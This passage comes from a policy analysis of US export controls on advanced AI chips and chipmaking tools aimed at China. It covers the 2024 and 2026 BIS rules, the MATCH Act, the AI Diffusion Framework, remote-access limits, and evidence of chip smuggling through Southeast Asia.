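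Servicing was another gap. According to a comment BIS published in 2023, no ally had restricted its own citizens' support for advanced chipmaking in China, and the new Dutch and Japanese rules did not add such a restriction. Immersion machines need regular maintenance, so a plant that bought them before 2023 could keep them running with the manufacturer's help. Components were also less tightly controlled than finished machines, although Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign valves, pumps and optics.

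Sales figures suggest that these gaps mattered. The House select committee on China reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Although much of it was for older kinds of chip and Chinese plants were stockpiling, purchases would not have risen this much under an effective equipment embargo.

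### The December 2024 rules

BIS issued two rules on December 2, 2024. One added equipment, software and memory to the control list and extended US jurisdiction over foreign tools. The other added 140 organizations to the Entity List and removed three from a program that let trusted plants in China receive US goods without individual licenses (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The 140 included chip plants and makers of tools that might replace American ones. BIS did not include CXMT, China's main DRAM maker.

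BIS added controls on software for designing and producing advanced chips. A key that unlocks a controlled program now needs the same export license as the program, so an American vendor can't renew a Chinese customer's subscription to controlled design tools without one.

**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor. BIS controls a stack if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and takes up about 120 square millimeters, which gives a ratio of nearly 7. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was over the limit. The control mattered because almost all of the world's HBM came from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. However, memory already packaged with a processor falls under the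 limits for that processor, so every H20 that Nvidia sold in China included HBM that Huawei could not have bought separately.

BIS also changed the definition of advanced DRAM from one based on half-pitch to one based on memory cell area (under 0.0019 square micrometers) or chip density (over 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter). In January 2025 it added DRAM with more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon, the type of connection used to wire HBM stacks together.

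BIS created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. One covers listed tools going to China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of tools going to Entity List companies that BIS marks with a "Footnote 5". Under both, a tool meets the US technology test if it contains a chip made with US technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip plant uses US tools, so on paper very little equipment falls outside the rules.

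BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that had their own controls or were likely to adopt them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list. The exemption kept the allies cooperating but left the two most important foreign suppliers under their own governments' narrower rules.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a license exception that allows limited exports, under strict conditions, to less advanced plants that make older chips.

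### Foundries and undisclosed customers

A Chinese company that can't get a chip made at home may be able to order it abroad through another company. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC, even though US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The chip matched a design that a Chinese company called Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo and 15 others to the Entity List in January 2025.

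Foundries had relied largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. BIS (2025) found this inadequate because a contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS's earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM, missed smaller chips that were still over the limit. A customer could also order chips with just under 50 billion transistors each and pay another company to combine several in one package.

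BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip. The presumption covers logic chips at 16/14 nm or below and those with non-planar transistors, so it catches phone and car processors too. There are three main ways to overcome it:

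1. The designer is on BIS's approved list, or counts as "authorized". Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
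3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

The transistor count is a crude measure of performance, but the companies handling the chip can check it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer keeps its authorized status for only 180 days after it applies.

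In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a license for advanced chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean trade press identified the main loss as the approved-packager route, which had let foundries process orders from third-country designers quickly. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, said the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies, and warned of lost business for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies.

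The new limits make sense because the old route relied on transistor counts, which can show that a chip is small but not who will end up with it.

### Can China make enough chips of its own?

The case for the controls depends on China being unable to make adequate substitutes soon. Huawei is the main test of this, since it designs China's leading AI chips and SMIC manufactures most of them.

Huawei is reportedly making 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* by FAI, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some outside analysts put the figure much higher.

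The chips are weaker than Nvidia's, however. Huawei lists the 950PR at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H200. 750,000 of them therefore have the processing power of roughly 380,000 H200s. BIS approved more than twice that many American chips for China in six months, and the H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would alone provide more processing power than Huawei's 950PR production for the year. Washington's licensing decisions and Beijing's willingness to accept the chips can therefore change China's supply more than a year of Huawei's growth can.

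The 950PR also trails the H200 in memory speed, reading 1,600 gigabytes per second, a third of the H200's rate. Huawei says it developed this memory itself. Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung's HBM before the December 2024 rule, but those supplies are limited. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make enough HBM in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C chips. If that was roughly right, memory may be limiting Huawei as much as SMIC is.

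Yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are harder to estimate. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for the 910C had reached nearly 40%, double that of a year earlier. The figure is almost two years old and SMIC has probably improved since, but without EUV machines it still has to use multiple exposures, which lower yields.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei's much smaller chip output and the lower energy efficiency of its best chips. Electricity is not the obstacle, since China has plenty.

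The evidence looks different for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek didn't claim to have trained the model on them. But it published its inference code for the chips, which makes it easier for other Chinese companies to switch to them and reduces dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software.

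So the premise is true for quantity and the largest training runs, at least for now. It is already doubtful for everyday use of AI, where a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if Huawei can make more.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

ASML has argued that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. ASML has a financial interest in opposing a blockade, since China accounts for about 20% of its sales this year. But BIS's December 2024 rule offers some support for the argument. It describes China responding to the restrictions by funding chip research and domestic toolmakers and by building alternative plants.

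BIS replies in the same document that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Chinese policies from well before the first AI chip controls support this. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic production a year later.

Both accounts can be true, because one is about what Beijing wanted and the other is about how fast it achieved it. Before 2022, Beijing could fund Chinese toolmakers but couldn't easily get them customers. Chinese plants preferred foreign tools, which worked better, so domestic toolmakers had few production lines on which to find and fix faults in their machines. The controls gave the plants a reason to accept worse machines. This probably sped up progress in deposition and etching, where Chinese companies already had usable products.

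Lithography is a stronger case for the controls, because demand alone isn't enough to produce an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If those dates hold, the controls have delayed China by several years at the most advanced nodes but strengthened Chinese competitors elsewhere. Whether that result is worthwhile depends on how decisive one expects the next few years of AI to be.

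Leaky controls get the worst of both, since they give China the motive to replace foreign tools and leave it time to stockpile them.

### The MATCH Act and the Affiliates Rule

On April 2, 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to close the gaps between US and allied controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). That would in effect end the December 2024 exemption.

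The bill covers immersion lithography, very-low-temperature etching and key components. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, expects it to hit SMIC but spare plants in China that American or allied companies control. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sets a presumption of denial for exports to key Chinese plants and requires licenses for servicing equipment there. Pete Ricketts, one of the Senate sponsors, argued that the existing "patchwork" of rules lets Beijing use front companies and holds American firms to stricter limits than their foreign competitors (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

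The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22. In July, lawmakers expected to attach it and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Congress was still negotiating in late November, and the bill had not become law by early December.

European opposition has grown. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, and the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). He also said there was no leakage from Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the continued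 servicing of machines in China, unless he meant only that companies were obeying the European rules.

The Affiliates Rule, which covers any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, also targeted the front companies that Ricketts complained about. Washington had suspended it in exchange for a pause in China's rare earth export controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. The rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

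## Controls on the rest of the world: country limits, diversion and remote access

Huawei can't yet supply enough chips, so Chinese companies have looked for American ones in other countries. Smugglers bring some into China after a legal sale elsewhere, a practice officials call diversion. A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia and keep them there, or rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owns. Export law is best suited to diversion, because a controlled good crosses a border without a license. It is less suited to the other two methods, because the subsidiary's chips stay outside China and a company that rents chips doesn't own them.

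### The 2023 tests: country and headquarters

The October 2022 rule covered sales to China, so a dealer in Dubai or a Chinese company's branch in Vietnam could buy an A100 without a license. In October 2023 BIS added one test aimed at diversion and another at subsidiaries.

To limit diversion, BIS extended the license requirement to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners. The countries added included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. But BIS had drawn up these groups for other purposes, such as controlling missile technology. Singapore and Malaysia were in none of them, so dealers there could still buy chips without a license.

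The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test to cover subsidiaries. It requires a license for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS later cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A seller can usually look up who owns a customer. But the test doesn't cover a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent, even if it has many Chinese clients.

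### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to replace this patchwork with one system for the whole world. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips away from a few countries. The Framework also dealt with where companies could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere and then set different terms for three groups of countries:

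| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the UK | No license for companies based there, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Presumption of denial, as before |
| Everyone else | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Approval up to a limit on total compute |

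Each country in the last group was limited to 790 million TPP (the processing measure in the chip rules) for 2025 to 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s at about 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its limit and would then refuse. A government that gave the US security assurances could get its limit doubled.

BIS said the limits would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier. A rough calculation supports that. If one developer had all 50,000 chips and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 10^26 training operations in about two months. BIS knew of no openly published model trained with that many operations. But a country's limit also had to cover all its ordinary data centers, so any one developer would have had far fewer chips.

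Trusted data center operators could exceed the country limits. Companies based in partner countries could apply for a single authorization to build almost anywhere, as long as they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in partner countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

Operators from other countries, except arms-embargoed ones, could apply for approval one country at a time. Each approval came with its own limit, which rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to lag the largest training clusters by about a year. In an example from BIS's guidance, a company's chips count against the host country's limit until the company gains trusted status, and then against its own. A single trusted operator could therefore have had six times as many chips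 as the default limit for an entire country. The country limits mainly pressured operators to accept BIS's security conditions.

Each buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license after certifying that it was within the limit. The exemption spared universities and smaller companies most of the paperwork, but it relied heavily on buyers telling the truth.

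### Model weights

The Framework also created the first export control on AI models, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters needed a license to send these weights abroad, and BIS would presume denial for any destination outside the partner group. The control also applied to weights that foreign developers had produced on American chips.

BIS reasoned that training a model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but a thief can copy the finished weights in moments. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Using a model over the internet remained unrestricted, because the customer never receives the weights.

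BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best public closed ones, so the control would now protect little except the newest releases.

### The arguments over the Framework

The best argument for a worldwide system is that smugglers can move to another country faster than BIS can write rules. If every large sale needs a license or a trusted buyer, BIS also learns where the chips are. In November 2026, BIS had to add five countries that the Framework had already covered, which supports this argument.

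Chip companies objected to both the Framework and the way BIS issued it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its formal comments that export controls are an important security tool, but it had complained in January that BIS rushed out the Framework without meaningful advice from industry and that the rule would hand markets to foreign competitors. The warning about competitors was weak in the short run, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China, but stronger in the long run, because a government that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to look for another supplier.

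Partner governments disliked how BIS had sorted them. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the partner group, so a German company could buy chips without a limit while a Polish one faced an allocation. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also made little sense because goods move freely within the EU's single market.

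In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis doubted that the Framework would much reduce total chip shipments. It expected companies to build more in partner countries, and the big American cloud companies to take over much of the business elsewhere. That would have hurt smaller cloud companies, but it was close to what BIS wanted.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the Framework, but this did not repeal the regulation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Framework was still legally in effect. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce was required to submit to Congress.

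The gap between the text and the policy made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. The Framework had moved the 2023 test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether they still needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how BIS settled the matter a year later. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the test had applied continuously since November 17, 2023, and that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had.

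BIS had promised a replacement for the Framework. In the meantime, the administration approved large sales one at a time. In November 2025, for example, it authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each.

According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule of November 19, 2026 formally repealed most of the Framework, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights, and restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies to destinations worldwide. It also kept a license exception that lets manufacturers outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips for development, production or storage, but they may not use those chips to train models.

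### Why renting was legal

The EAR regulate goods, software and technology. When a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Malaysia, it sends data to the chip and gets results back, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, long before anyone needed thousands of chips to train a language model. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

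A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips that it could not legally buy. The Framework had addressed this only in part, by requiring buyers in partner countries who used its main license exception to promise not to rent outsiders enough compute to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires buyers to screen their remote users, but only for chips sold under that policy.

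### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule amid a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response. The Commerce Department had already been finalizing a remote access rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, but BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the published version. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

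The rule controls the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies covered by the headquarters test.

**The threshold.** Compute is significant above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the calculation is:

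12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can provide Chinese companies with at most 757 H200s, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s would be well over the limit, but 757 H200s could do the same amount of work in about five months. The rule therefore blocks training at the frontier, but a company willing to take longer can still train a model like V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024.

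**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. Otherwise an operator could split a large cluster across several buildings to stay under a limit. Sites without these links count separately, which makes some sense because chips that can't exchange data quickly are of little use for training one large model together.

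The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also covers later transfers, including changes of use. If a Thai operator buys chips for local customers and later switches them to a Chinese tenant, the control can apply even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

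Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The requirement covers all customers except qualifying companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, and exporters must report sales to those companies. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can, much as it could under the Framework.

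**Existing services.** A data center that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license for that service or "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would apply to future chips because the operator already has the old ones. Morrison Foerster also says that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier projects that served Chinese customers. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reason to contest those assertions. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

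Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a large gap in the controls, and it exists because a chip that stays in the country isn't exported.

### Can anyone know where the chips are?

The case for the controls depends on sellers and officials being able to know where the chips are and who uses them. The size and wide range of smuggling estimates suggest that they often don't know. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

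Nanos and colleagues estimate a much higher total so far: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. Part of their evidence is public trade data. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so the mismatch shows that many servers passed through third countries. That alone doesn't prove smuggling, because most kinds of server are legal to sell to China.

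Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of machines with eight top AI chips and far too high for ordinary servers. Licensed H200s have to come through the United States, so they probably don't explain these shipments. Nanos and colleagues put the 2026 trade at $11 billion or more, and even a third of that would be a serious failure of the controls. Their figure is inferred from customs categories that don't identify chips, and SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed data behind its estimates.

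Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed many of them on to China. The case suggests that investigators can find large schemes, but only after the chips have been shipped.

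Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is a case that involves all three problems. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether the company, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping China get around the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access.

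If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, kept its chips outside China and only rented them out, the rentals were legal under BIS's old position. If it had a Chinese parent, the sellers needed licenses. If chips went on to China, that was diversion. Officials have to find out where the chips are, who controls the company and who its customers are, but an inspector who visits a data center can establish only where the chips are. Checking the customers means relying on the operator's records, which may list only a shell company.

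BIS has few people to enforce these controls. According to CNAS, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. Its budget that year was about $191 million, less than a tenth of what Megaspeed had reportedly spent on chips.

The November rule may depend more on companies' fear of breaking it than on BIS's inspectors. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, and says Chinese developers may move training to China while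 continuing to run models abroad.

These effects are only a few weeks old, and shipments may resume once BIS starts granting licenses. But they suggest that a few large suppliers can cut off a whole region without anyone determining which customers are honest. This hurts every buyer there, including those with no Chinese clients.
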